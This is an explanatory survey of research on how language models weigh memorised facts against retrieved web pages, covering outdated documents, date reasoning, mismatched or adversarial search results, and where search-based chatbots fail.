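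Sun and colleagues found instructions less reliable. They chose questions with more than one defensible answer and identified which answer each model favoured. When instructed to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 was still about 31 points less accurate if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if it agreed. When instructed to rely only on memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. These questions were harder than Jeripity Venkata's because the model had to explain itself and then choose among four options.

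Telling a model that something is out of date may also fail. Bae and colleagues asked three small Llama models to write Python code, then told them that a function or operator in their code was deprecated (no longer recommended). Even the largest model, with eight billion parameters, kept using the old one most of the time. The deprecations were fictional, and Python is very unlikely to drop a basic operator, so continuing to use it was somewhat reasonable. But real software libraries do deprecate functions, and a model needs to stop using an old function when the documentation marks it as deprecated, even if it has seen that function in thousands of programs.

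Wording can matter as much as instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement about Poland's capital, followed by either the question "What is the capital of Poland?" or the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Such wording differences changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 points within a single model. Models therefore have no fixed tendency to prefer memory or documents, and a figure from one experiment may not apply to a question phrased differently.

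Their results also show that the effect of popularity varies between models. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries that people write about often. Larger models generally relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. But the effect of popularity disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest models tested. These two may have had enough training data to firmly memorise facts about even rarely mentioned countries, or general word frequencies may not match the text they learned from. Even the least-known countries are much better known than Kelderby Town.

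### Are changing facts harder to overwrite?

Most of these experiments use facts that never change. Marjanović and colleagues tested whether a fact's tendency to change affects how a model responds to a document. They took 2,495 questions whose facts people had edited in Wikidata, 2,500 whose facts nobody had edited, and 694 with disputed answers. For the edited and unedited facts, they replaced the answer in a Wikipedia passage with a similar answer, then gave the passages to three models with about seven billion parameters each.

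Their measure of persuasion covers the whole range of a model's answers. The model answers each question several times without the passage and several times with it, and software groups answers that mean the same thing. The score is then

persuasion = (1 / (*R* × *U*)) × Σ KL(*p*ᵣ, *p*ᵤ), summed over every pair of groups

where *R* and *U* are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, and *p*ᵣ and *p*ᵤ are the probability distributions for each group. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. A high score means that the passage moved the answers a long way.

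Passages changed models' answers most for facts that had rarely or never changed. They had less effect on facts with several past values, even though a model is presumably less certain of those. In a 2025 keynote, Augenstein described a fact's changeability, ahead of the fact's popularity, as the strongest and most consistent sign that a passage would fail to change a model's answer. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that several competing answers in the weights are harder to displace than one.

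The effect is small. Jeripity Venkata reports a correlation of −0.27 between edits and persuasion, compared with −0.10 for popularity. Squaring these correlations shows that edits account for about 7% of the variation and popularity for about 1%. The persuasion score also measures how far the answers moved, which isn't quite the same as whether the model gave the passage's answer.

Jeripity Venkata tested the idea again and got the opposite result. Popularity strongly predicted which answers the five newer models would keep, while the number of Wikidata edits did not. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to PopQA's facts being stable, whereas Marjanović and colleagues included questions such as who is prime minister. This can't be entirely right, because Marjanović and colleagues also drew their edited facts from PopQA. A likelier reason is that they counted edits to the particular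 fact, while Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry.

The shared source also weakens the original finding. If many of the edited facts are like a film's genre, the edits may record corrections or differences of opinion instead of changes in the world. So the claim that a model's memory of changing facts is hard to override with new evidence is plausible but not well established. Nobody has yet tested it on a large set of facts with known popularity and dates of change.

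Augenstein reports that, in a study of claims paired with real retrieved documents, conflicts between documents and memory were much rarer than artificial tests suggest, and models rejected documents less often than in those tests. The models made more use of assertive, direct text and of evidence published after the claim, and less use of long documents. An official announcement has most of these advantages, but it can help only if the search finds it.

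### Newer facts that the model holds but doesn't use

Models sometimes give outdated answers even though the current fact is in their weights. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 changes of office-holder recorded in Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They asked four small open models a plain question about each change, such as "Who is the head coach of this team?", and a dated question that began with "As of" and a year in the newer office-holder's term.

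They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the old and new names. A record counted as a conflict if the old name was more probable with the plain question and the new name was clearly more probable with the dated question. They also required the new name to be reasonably probable with the dated question, to exclude facts the model had never learned.

A date prefix restored the newer answer in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. In these cases, the right date in the question is enough, and the model doesn't need a document. But the researchers had selected the conflicts partly because a dated question worked, so the selection partly accounts for the high success rate.

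This kind of conflict is also fairly rare, occurring in 4.1% to 10.3% of the records that passed the knowledge check. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, which comes to about 7% of all records, while the models preferred the old name in around 54%. The newer fact was therefore demonstrably available in only about one in eight of the cases where Llama preferred the old name. Many of the rest are probably chance, because a model that knows neither person will favour the old name about half the time.

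Hossain and colleagues then looked for the source of the preference inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the internal state. The researchers recorded this state at the last word of the dated question and copied it to the same position in the plain question, one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, copying the state changed the answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of cases. The effective layers were mostly in the later part of each model, which suggests that both names are available and that the choice between them happens late.

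Heads of state had by far the highest conflict rate, up to 23.5% in one model. This makes sense if the problem arises only when the training text covers both the earlier and the later leader well. The problem comes from facts changing, and it probably affects popular subjects most. If Kelderby's last change of coach before the training cutoff was mentioned only once, the model may never have learned the newer name. Even if it did, rare facts are hard for a model to recall.

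### What year the model takes it to be

The answer to "Who coaches Kelderby Town?" depends on the current date, which a model has to get from its prompt or infer from its training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the inferred year in two ways. They asked the model for the current year. They also gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and recorded whether it favoured past-tense verbs ("was", "were") or present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They counted the first year for which the model no longer favoured the past tense as its present.

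Across 13 base models, the year implied by verb tense was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Instruction-tuned models gave similar answers when asked directly. By default, then, models place the present near the end of their training text, when Oakes still had the job.

Most chatbots receive today's date in a hidden prompt, but the date may not affect everything they write. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to use such a prompt, then tested it with 351 different years. The model named the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Among nine other models, the tenses matched at most 53.3% of the time, even for models that always named the right year.

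A model can thus report that it is December 2026 and still use grammar that treats 2025 as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether this leads to outdated facts, and it may be harmless. But stating the date doesn't prevent outdated answers, since models still gave some in Walters and colleagues' *Retrieved but Not Read*, where every question included the date.

### Retrieved but not read

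Walters and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about real search because they used changes that really happened. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported. The facts cover drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths of notable people (43), senior company officers (13) and the classification of chemicals (8).

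The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, with OpenAI's own web search. Luna searched in every episode but answered without opening a page in 53.6% of them. The error about PayPal's chief executive came from this test. Luna had restricted its search to PayPal's own site. The question, the model's memory and an old article on that site all pointed to Alex Chriss, so it isn't possible to tell which caused the error.

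To compare models fairly, the researchers then saved one list of ten search results for each of 223 facts and gave the same lists to Luna and six versions of open models. They added the page with the correct answer to any list that lacked it, so a wrong answer in this test can't be due to search missing the page.

These are the results for all seven, combined across several types of question:

| What the model did | Stale answers | Citations that contradict the answer |
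|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Stale answers were about five times as common when a model relied on snippets as when it cited a page it had opened. However, the models chose whether to open a page, so the table doesn't prove that opening one prevents errors. Weaker models may read less and also make more mistakes for other reasons. Qwen3-8B opened no page in 76% of episodes and had the lowest accuracy. But Gemma 4 31B opened none in 65% and was still 92% accurate on open questions, about the same as gpt-oss-120b, which opened none in only 2.6%.

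When asked directly for the current value, the models with search were right in 86% to 95% of cases, excluding those where they declined to answer. Luna got only 23% of such questions right without search. The models therefore usually replace an outdated memory when they can reach the current page. The true failure rates may be somewhat higher than reported, because most prompts asked for a final verdict in a fixed format, which reduced Luna's endorsements of false claims by 17.5 points in a separate check without search.

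Sports had the worst results. The open models gave stale answers in 20.2% of sports episodes where they read only snippets, compared with 2.1% of the episodes where they cited an opened page, although there were only 48 of the latter. The snippets help explain this. For 72% of the sports facts, at least one snippet named the player's new club, and for 70%, at least one named the old club. A model that read only snippets therefore often saw documents that conflicted with each other as well as with its memory. For drug labels, by contrast, no snippet contained the old value.

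Some questions were hard for every model. On saved-list questions for which Luna had given a stale answer on the live web, the open models and Luna gave stale answers 12.9% of the time. The rate was only 5.0% on questions for which Luna had avoided a stale answer. Questions about a coach who has just moved may be hard in this way, because the old and new names are likely to appear side by side in the results.

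### Putting the page in front of the model

Walters and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they, not the model, controlled access to the page. They asked three models to check 50 outdated claims about which club an athlete played for. Each model answered without evidence, with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt, and with the list of search results. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claim (the totals vary because some replies were empty):

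| Model | No evidence | Page in the prompt | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 | 11 of 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 | 16 of 49 |

Supplying the page removed nearly all the errors for Gemma and gpt-oss. Gemma had opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search. The improvement is stronger evidence than the comparison of snippets and opened pages, but supplying the page also removed the other nine results, some of which may have named the old club.

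Qwen3-8B accepted more outdated claims with evidence than without it. Without evidence, it probably rejected true claims too readily, since search raised its accuracy on true and false claims combined from 58% to 85%. But it still accepted 8 of the 49 outdated claims with the correct page in its prompt.

One reason may be that a long page separates the question from the answer. The researchers reran 157 failed attempts to find the outdated line in a short list of facts, this time repeating the question after each opened page. The models succeeded in 41 (26%), though some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt even without the repeated question.

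Walters and colleagues examined the remaining failures with the *logit lens*, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next words. These scores show roughly which answer the model would produce if processing stopped at that layer. A related method, the Jacobian lens, gave broadly similar results.

The prompts listed several facts about a player, including the old club, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". One version also included the player's current Wikipedia page. Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Adding his page raised Barcelona's score in one late layer of Qwen3-8B by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0, and the model then answered correctly.

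When Qwen3-8B failed to update its answer, the new club typically ranked above the old one at first, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. The page still raised the new club's score in the failures, though by less than in the successes. It also lowered the old club's score by far less than in the successes, and in Gemma hardly at all. In Qwen3-8B, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.5 and lowered the old club's by 7.4 when the model updated its answer, compared with 3.4 and 2.4 when it didn't.

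So the model had registered the new club in these cases, but the page hadn't weakened the old answer enough. The readings don't prove that this caused the error, because the researchers didn't alter the late layers to see whether the answer changed. Qwen3-8B also had only 13 failures, gpt-oss-20b 34 and Gemma 9. The prompt stated the old club, so the old answer had support from both the text and memory, much as it would if a search for Kelderby's coach returned last season's match reports.

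## When an outdated or mismatched page misleads the model

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving up a correct answer because a retrieved page contradicts it. Suppose a newer model, trained in 2027, has learned that Anna Lindqvist coaches Kelderby Town. Someone asks who the coach is, and the search returns a staff page from September 2026 that lists Martin Oakes. The model answers "Martin Oakes", although it would have answered correctly without the search.

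Outdated pages are a problem only for facts that change. If the subject is obscure, a model is less likely to answer correctly without retrieval, so an outdated page is less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. But when the model would have been right, the search is less likely to return a second page that corrects the first. A current page can also mislead the model if it answers a slightly different question.

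### One outdated document against a correct memory

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this failure with 317 "reversals", questions whose correct answer changed when official guidance or rules changed. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. In one medical example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but newer guidance has withdrawn or narrowed that advice. In a legal example, the US Supreme Court ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies in 2024.

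The researchers ask each question without documents, then again with one outdated document in the prompt. If *E* is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without documents, then

poisoning rate = (1/|*E*|) × Σ wrong(*i*), summed over every question *i* in *E*

where wrong(*i*) is 1 if the model no longer gives the current answer after seeing the outdated document, and 0 if it still does. Questions that the model got wrong from the start don't count, so the rate measures only the harm that the document does.

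In the mildest version of the test, the document is a single line that gives its year and the old recommendation, and the prompt includes no instruction to trust it. On the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) and Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 19 of 51 (37%). Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Each model lost another 19 correct answers and regained none. Without that instruction, calling the document "most current" raised Qwen's rate to 61% but barely changed Llama's. The label made no clear difference to either model when the instruction was included.

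The presence of a document doesn't by itself explain these errors. Six open models also received the current document for each of the 87 medical questions, and none of their correct answers became wrong. They also gave the current answer to 97% to 100% of the questions they had answered wrong without documents. This test included the instruction to follow the document, so it doesn't measure how readily models accept a current document without that instruction.

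The other subjects gave lower rates. These are the shares of correct answers that four open models abandoned when the prompt both called the document "most current" and told them to follow it:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

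Larger models were no safer overall. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly in every subject, but when given one outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost a smaller share in law (12 of 46) and in the small samples for software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15). Old medical advice may be especially persuasive because it is seldom plainly false. Many heart patients still take beta-blockers, for instance, whereas a court either has or hasn't overruled a decision.

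Putting only one document in the prompt simplifies search in a way that makes the test harder for the model. Search results usually include several pages, at least one of which may be current, and a search-augmented model can open another page or search again. The test documents also state the old advice in one clear line, without surrounding text that might suggest its age. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a chatbot with web search gives up a correct answer.

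The prompt is more realistic for a company chatbot that searches a small collection of manuals and receives only the best match. Developers of such systems often tell the model to rely on the documents, much as the follow instruction does. The prompt also resembles a search about an obscure subject that finds only one page, although in that case the model will seldom already know the current answer.

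### Knowing the date and knowing what still applies

An outdated document was once correct, so a model can't judge from its content alone whether it still holds. To test whether models take the date into account, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document twice and chose between the old and new answers each time. The two prompts differed only in the date of the question, which was before the change in one, when the old answer was right, and after it in the other, when the old answer was wrong.

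The researchers then calculated an "applicability gap", the share of old answers before the change minus the share after it. The gap is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for one that ignores the date, whichever answer it usually gives. In two further versions, they also stated in the prompt when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
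|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even the large models rarely switched when given only the dates. When the end date was stated, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly on all 50 questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on 47 or 50, depending on the format.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the dates alone don't contain the answer. If a document is from 2015 and the question is from 2025, the model must still recall whether and when the advice changed in between. The small gaps could therefore come from missing knowledge as well as from a failure to use the date. A stated end date would reduce the task to comparing two dates, but most web pages give only a publication date. Kelderby's old staff page, for example, doesn't state that it stopped being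 accurate in November 2026.

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models, using up to 20 questions on which each model had switched correctly. They copied the model's internal state at the question's date from one prompt into the other. This transferred almost all of the preference for one answer over the other, while copying the state at the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the components that carried this preference also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare things, which needs a clear end date.

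Laws and regulations add a complication because an old version stays correct for the period it covered. A question about the import duty in March 2015 needs the version in force then, even if later ones exist. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) presents 3,050 such questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025, written in a mix of Bangla and English. The best of nine models averaged 68.5% across eight kinds of task. In the hardest task, where the model has to reject a confident statement in the prompt that is based on the wrong version, accuracy reached only 26.7%.

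That task has just 116 questions, and the scoring is strict. If the reference answer contains one date, a reply that gets the date wrong scores zero, even if the duty rate is right. The low score may partly reflect this, but it suggests that models find the right version more easily than they reject a wrong one. Customs orders like these are probably both obscure and likely to change, although Sobhani and colleagues didn't measure the two effects separately.

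Even the most recently published version may not be the one that applies. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* points out that a superseding document can be older than the one it replaces, because publication dates and effective dates differ. For example, a government might publish a new duty rate in March that takes effect the following January, then publish a temporary rate in October that lasts until the end of December. In February, the March notice is in force even though the October notice is newer.

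### Old and current pages together

A search about a changing fact often returns both old and current pages. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm an old passage does when the current one is also present. Their software compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences whose facts had changed, and turned each pair of sentences into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. They tested three open models on 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions. The prompt gave today's date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the most current information.

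The fairest comparison holds the number of passages constant. Here the model receives three passages, one of which contains the current answer. The other two are either both irrelevant, or one irrelevant and one outdated:

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
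| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one more than tripled the share of wrong answers in every model. Adding more irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. Llama 3.1 70B was still right 92.6% of the time with six irrelevant passages and no outdated one.

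The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With only the current and outdated passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90.1% of the time when the newer one came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newer passage last, at 70.0% compared with 42.1% when it came first. Putting the newest results first might therefore improve one model's accuracy and greatly reduce another's.

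*HoH* isolates the effect of the page less well than the medical and legal test does. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before any of the changes in *HoH*, so the outdated passage will often have agreed with the model's memory. Some of the errors in the table may therefore come from outdated memory reinforced by the old passage, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

Each old passage is also an earlier version of the same article, while real outdated pages, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, come from many different sources. It isn't clear which way this affects the results. Near-identical sentences make the disagreement easy to notice, but they leave the model with little except the date to choose between them.

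A model can recognise that a page is outdated and still use it. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise the current passage as current and the old one as outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B did both, 4% of its answers were wrong. When it recognised only the outdated passage, 36% were wrong, and when it recognised neither, 73% were. Questions on which the model misjudges both passages may be harder, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

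In a separate prompt, Ahmed and colleagues asked their two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, yet when told to follow those same documents, it abandoned 35 of its 53 correct answers. Its labels weren't very reliable, since it also called 39 of the 87 current documents superseded. Qwen2.5 7B called most of the outdated documents uncertain and was no better at keeping its correct answers.

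### When the newest page is the wrong one

A model could trust the newest page if outdated pages were the only danger. That rule works on *HoH*, where the outdated sentence always comes from an earlier copy of the article. It also works on most of LongSeal, a version of SealQA in which Pham and colleagues hide one page with the right answer among unhelpful ones. They collected up to 50 unhelpful pages for each question from ordinary Google results, related searches and a search restricted to pages from before 2023. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the dates in both tests and found that nearly all the misleading pages were older than the right one. A program that sorted the pages by date and copied from the newest one could therefore score well without resolving any disagreement.

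A newer page can be wrong for the question because it answers a narrower one. Suppose someone asks who has won the most Grammy awards for Album of the Year. The award also goes to the engineers who worked on the album, so the record doesn't have to belong to a singer. Hu and colleagues give examples of the pages a model might see:

- A page from before February 2024 gives the record to two engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, with four wins each. This was once true but is now outdated.
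- A page from 2026 gives the most wins *among artists* to Taylor Swift.

If the model also has a page with the current overall record, that page may be older than the 2026 page about Swift. Both pages name a record holder for the same award, so a model that favors the more recent page can easily conclude that Swift has overtaken the engineers. But the 2026 page gives a record that excludes engineers, and the words "among artists" are the only sign of this.

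The same thing could happen with Kelderby Town. A match report from last week might call Joseph Amadi "the Kelderby coach" and mention only once that the match was in the women's league. Because the report would be newer than the announcement of Lindqvist's appointment, a model could conclude that the club had changed coaches again.

### Testing different kinds of misleading pages

Hu and colleagues built a test called TREKBench-Ctrl to compare these dangers. It has 144 questions about fast-changing facts from FreshQA, SealQA and a third set called InfoDeepSeek. The model always receives the pages with the right answer, along with up to 20 distractors, and can't search for more. The researchers varied the distractors in four ways:

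- *Outdated*: older web pages that support a different answer.
- *Natural mix*: up to ten outdated pages and ten real pages that answer a neighbouring question. To find the second kind, software changed a condition in the question, such as "worldwide" to "in the United States", and favoured pages newer than the right one.
- *Adversarial, sources shown*: up to ten pages from the natural mix, five old pages with false new dates, and five copies of a right page edited to give a false answer. The altered pages carry invented addresses such as totally-real-news.info.
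- *Adversarial, sources hidden*: the same pages without any web addresses.

These are the shares of questions that three models answered correctly:

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With a natural mix | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Adversarial, sources shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
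| Adversarial, sources hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by six or seven points. Replacing about half of them with mismatched pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another nine points, though with so few questions the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 17. The same change lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by only two points. Mismatched pages are probably harder to handle than outdated ones, but how much harder is uncertain.

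The amount of text doesn't explain the drops, because the four settings had similar numbers of distractors and similar total lengths. In a separate check on the 64 SealQA questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.5% with five outdated pages and 57.8% with twenty, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Moving the right page to the start, middle or end made no clear difference either.

The adversarial scores need more caution. The models were told in the prompt that the documents disagreed because the fact had changed over time, and that they should find the latest value that still held. They weren't warned that some documents might be false, so a model that followed the instructions would naturally favour an old page with a false new date. When the sources are hidden, up to five edited pages can also contradict the right page in almost the same words, with nothing to identify them as fakes. Two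 people checked 30 of the questions and could still identify the right answer, but Hu and colleagues accept that some of the others may have become impossible to answer.

The models also got about 30% or more of the questions wrong when given only the right pages. Some of those errors come from the answer keys, because the researchers kept the original keys, including some answers they later found to be wrong.

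### Reliance on dates and source names

Hu and colleagues then tested how much the models relied on a page's date and web domain. They left the text of every page unchanged but swapped the dates of the right and outdated pages, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. In the adversarial setting, they swapped the domains instead, so that the right page appeared to come from a suspicious site and the false pages from real ones. This lowered accuracy by 23.6 points.

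The experiment shows that wrong labels can mislead a model even when the text is accurate, but not that using the labels is a mistake. If two pages name different record-holders, their dates are good evidence of which is current, and an address like totally-real-news.info is a good reason for doubt. A careful reader would therefore do worse after such swaps too. The effect of the dates is surprisingly small, perhaps because many pages also mention dates in their text.

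Dates can also affect which pages reach the model. Some systems use a language model to reorder the search results before another model answers from the best ones. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models in this role by adding invented publication dates to 100 passages per query. The lowest-ranked passage was dated 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier, so the top passage appeared to be from 1926. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places.

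The design probably exaggerates this effect. Because the top ten started with the oldest possible dates, any reshuffling would make them look newer. In a second test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of equally relevant passages, dated the one a model preferred to 1980 and dated the other to 2025. This reversed up to 25% of choices on average. The researchers never tried giving the preferred passage the newer date, so some reversals may have come merely from adding text to the passages. A preference for recent dates is still plausible, and it would help a model answer questions about Kelderby's coach but not about the architect of its stand.

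Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the effect of source names separately from dates. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation. The models couldn't have known the answer, much like a model reading about a very obscure subject. They measured the probability of each answer first without source names, then with each table attributed to an invented source. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 50% to 70% when its table is attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

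Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences are reasonable in general, but they could work against obscure subjects such as Kelderby Town, where the best source may be one supporter who goes to every match.

Repeating a claim from a less credible source in the prompt could make models favour it over a claim from a more credible one. If several statistics sites copied a small club's old staff list from each other, for example, the list might outweigh the club's own announcement. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

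### Removing misleading pages before the model answers

One possible remedy is to remove or demote misleading pages before the model answers. Hu and colleagues tried three methods. *Reranking* scores each page on relevance and date and keeps the best ten. With *filtering*, the model discards pages that are irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy. With *structured evidence*, the model lists the answer that each page supports and then compares those answers.

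Filtering worked best against adversarial pages. With sources shown, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. With sources hidden, it raised both models' scores from about 34% to 43.1%. Part of the gain may come from the wording, since the filtering prompt mentions untrustworthy information and the ordinary prompt doesn't. On the natural mix of outdated and mismatched pages, both models scored about three points lower with filtering than without it. The paper gives two very different sets of results for GLM-4.7-Flash with adversarial pages, one better than no filtering and one worse, so it is unclear whether filtering helped that model.

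Reranking and structured evidence brought little or no consistent improvement. A mismatched page can be recent and closely related to the question, so a score based on recency and relevance may rank it highly. Filtering at least makes the model check whether a page meets every condition in the question, but the results suggest models still miss conditions like "among artists".

Ahmed and colleagues tested a simpler defence that addressed only outdated documents. Their collection held one current and two outdated documents for each reversal, and the system passed only the top-ranked document to the model. Ordinary vector search ranked documents by similarity. The alternative weighted similarity and date equally and added a small bonus for documents that explicitly mentioned replacing earlier advice.

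With correct dates, the share of failures fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o on legal and medical questions. For example, GPT-4o's failures on medical questions fell from 62.1% to 52.9%. These shares appear to include questions that the models couldn't answer without documents, so they aren't comparable with the earlier poisoning rates. More than half the answers were still wrong in every case, possibly in part because the method scales dates across the whole collection, so a gap of a few years between two versions of the same advice adds little to the score.

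When the documents had no dates, the method made little difference. When the dates were wrong, it never selected the current document in any of the four subjects, which was worse than ignoring dates.

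## Which stage causes most of the errors

To answer a question about a recent or obscure fact, a search-based system needs a current page to exist, the search to find it, and the model to use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probabilities of these steps are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 for a well-known subject. The system then succeeds about 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 91% of the time. If the probabilities for a little-known club like Kelderby Town are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.90, it succeeds only about 57% of the time.

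Out of 100 such questions about Kelderby, 10 fail because no page exists, 27 because the search misses the page, and about 6 because the model doesn't use it. Finding 97% of the existing pages would raise the overall success rate to 79%, while using 95% of the pages found would raise it only to 60%. It therefore matters which stage fails most often in real systems.

The multiplication is exact only if each probability describes the questions that got through the previous stage. Researchers often measure the stages separately, and the stages may not be independent. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 0.99 chance of finding the page and a 0.99 chance of using it, and the other half are hard, with chances of 0.41 and 0.81. The averages are 0.70 and 0.90, which multiply to 63%, but the chain succeeds 66% of the time because the two failures tend to occur on the same questions. The dependence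 could also lower the success rate, since models more readily accept a document about an obscure subject, so a page that is hard to find may be easy to use. The multiplication also leaves out the questions a model sometimes answers correctly from memory, without any page.

Classifying each failure by the first stage that went wrong also hides errors at later stages. In 37 of the 43 failures about Kelderby, the model never received the page, so nobody can tell whether it would have used it.

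### Six chatbots and the day's news

Two 2026 audits of real systems disagree about which stage causes most of the errors. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, attribute most errors to retrieval, while Hu and colleagues attribute most to what the model does after retrieval.

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top articles from six BBC news services. Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 2,100 questions, each with five options. A typical question asks what made NASA abort its first fuelling rehearsal for the Artemis II mission (a hydrogen leak). Six chatbots answered the questions on the same day, using their own companies' search tools. These are some of the results:

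| Chatbot | US and Canada | Hindi | All six services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 69.0% |

The answer options make the questions easier. When the researchers asked the same questions without them on one day in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, with drops of 11 to 22 points depending on the model. Options let a model rule out wrong answers, and they may also suggest search terms.

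Most of these facts are new, but few replace an older answer. The main difficulty is closer to obscurity than to rapid change, because a question may ask for a detail that only a few articles report. Some chatbots also had to answer without the original article. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, and Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini almost never cited it. They could usually find the answer elsewhere, but they probably couldn't find a detail that only the BBC had reported.

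Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories, giving each answer a single label:

| Category | Share of errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search returned little or nothing relevant |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The model used a related source that gave different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
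| Inference override | 8.2% | The model preferred its own reasoning to the evidence |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation |
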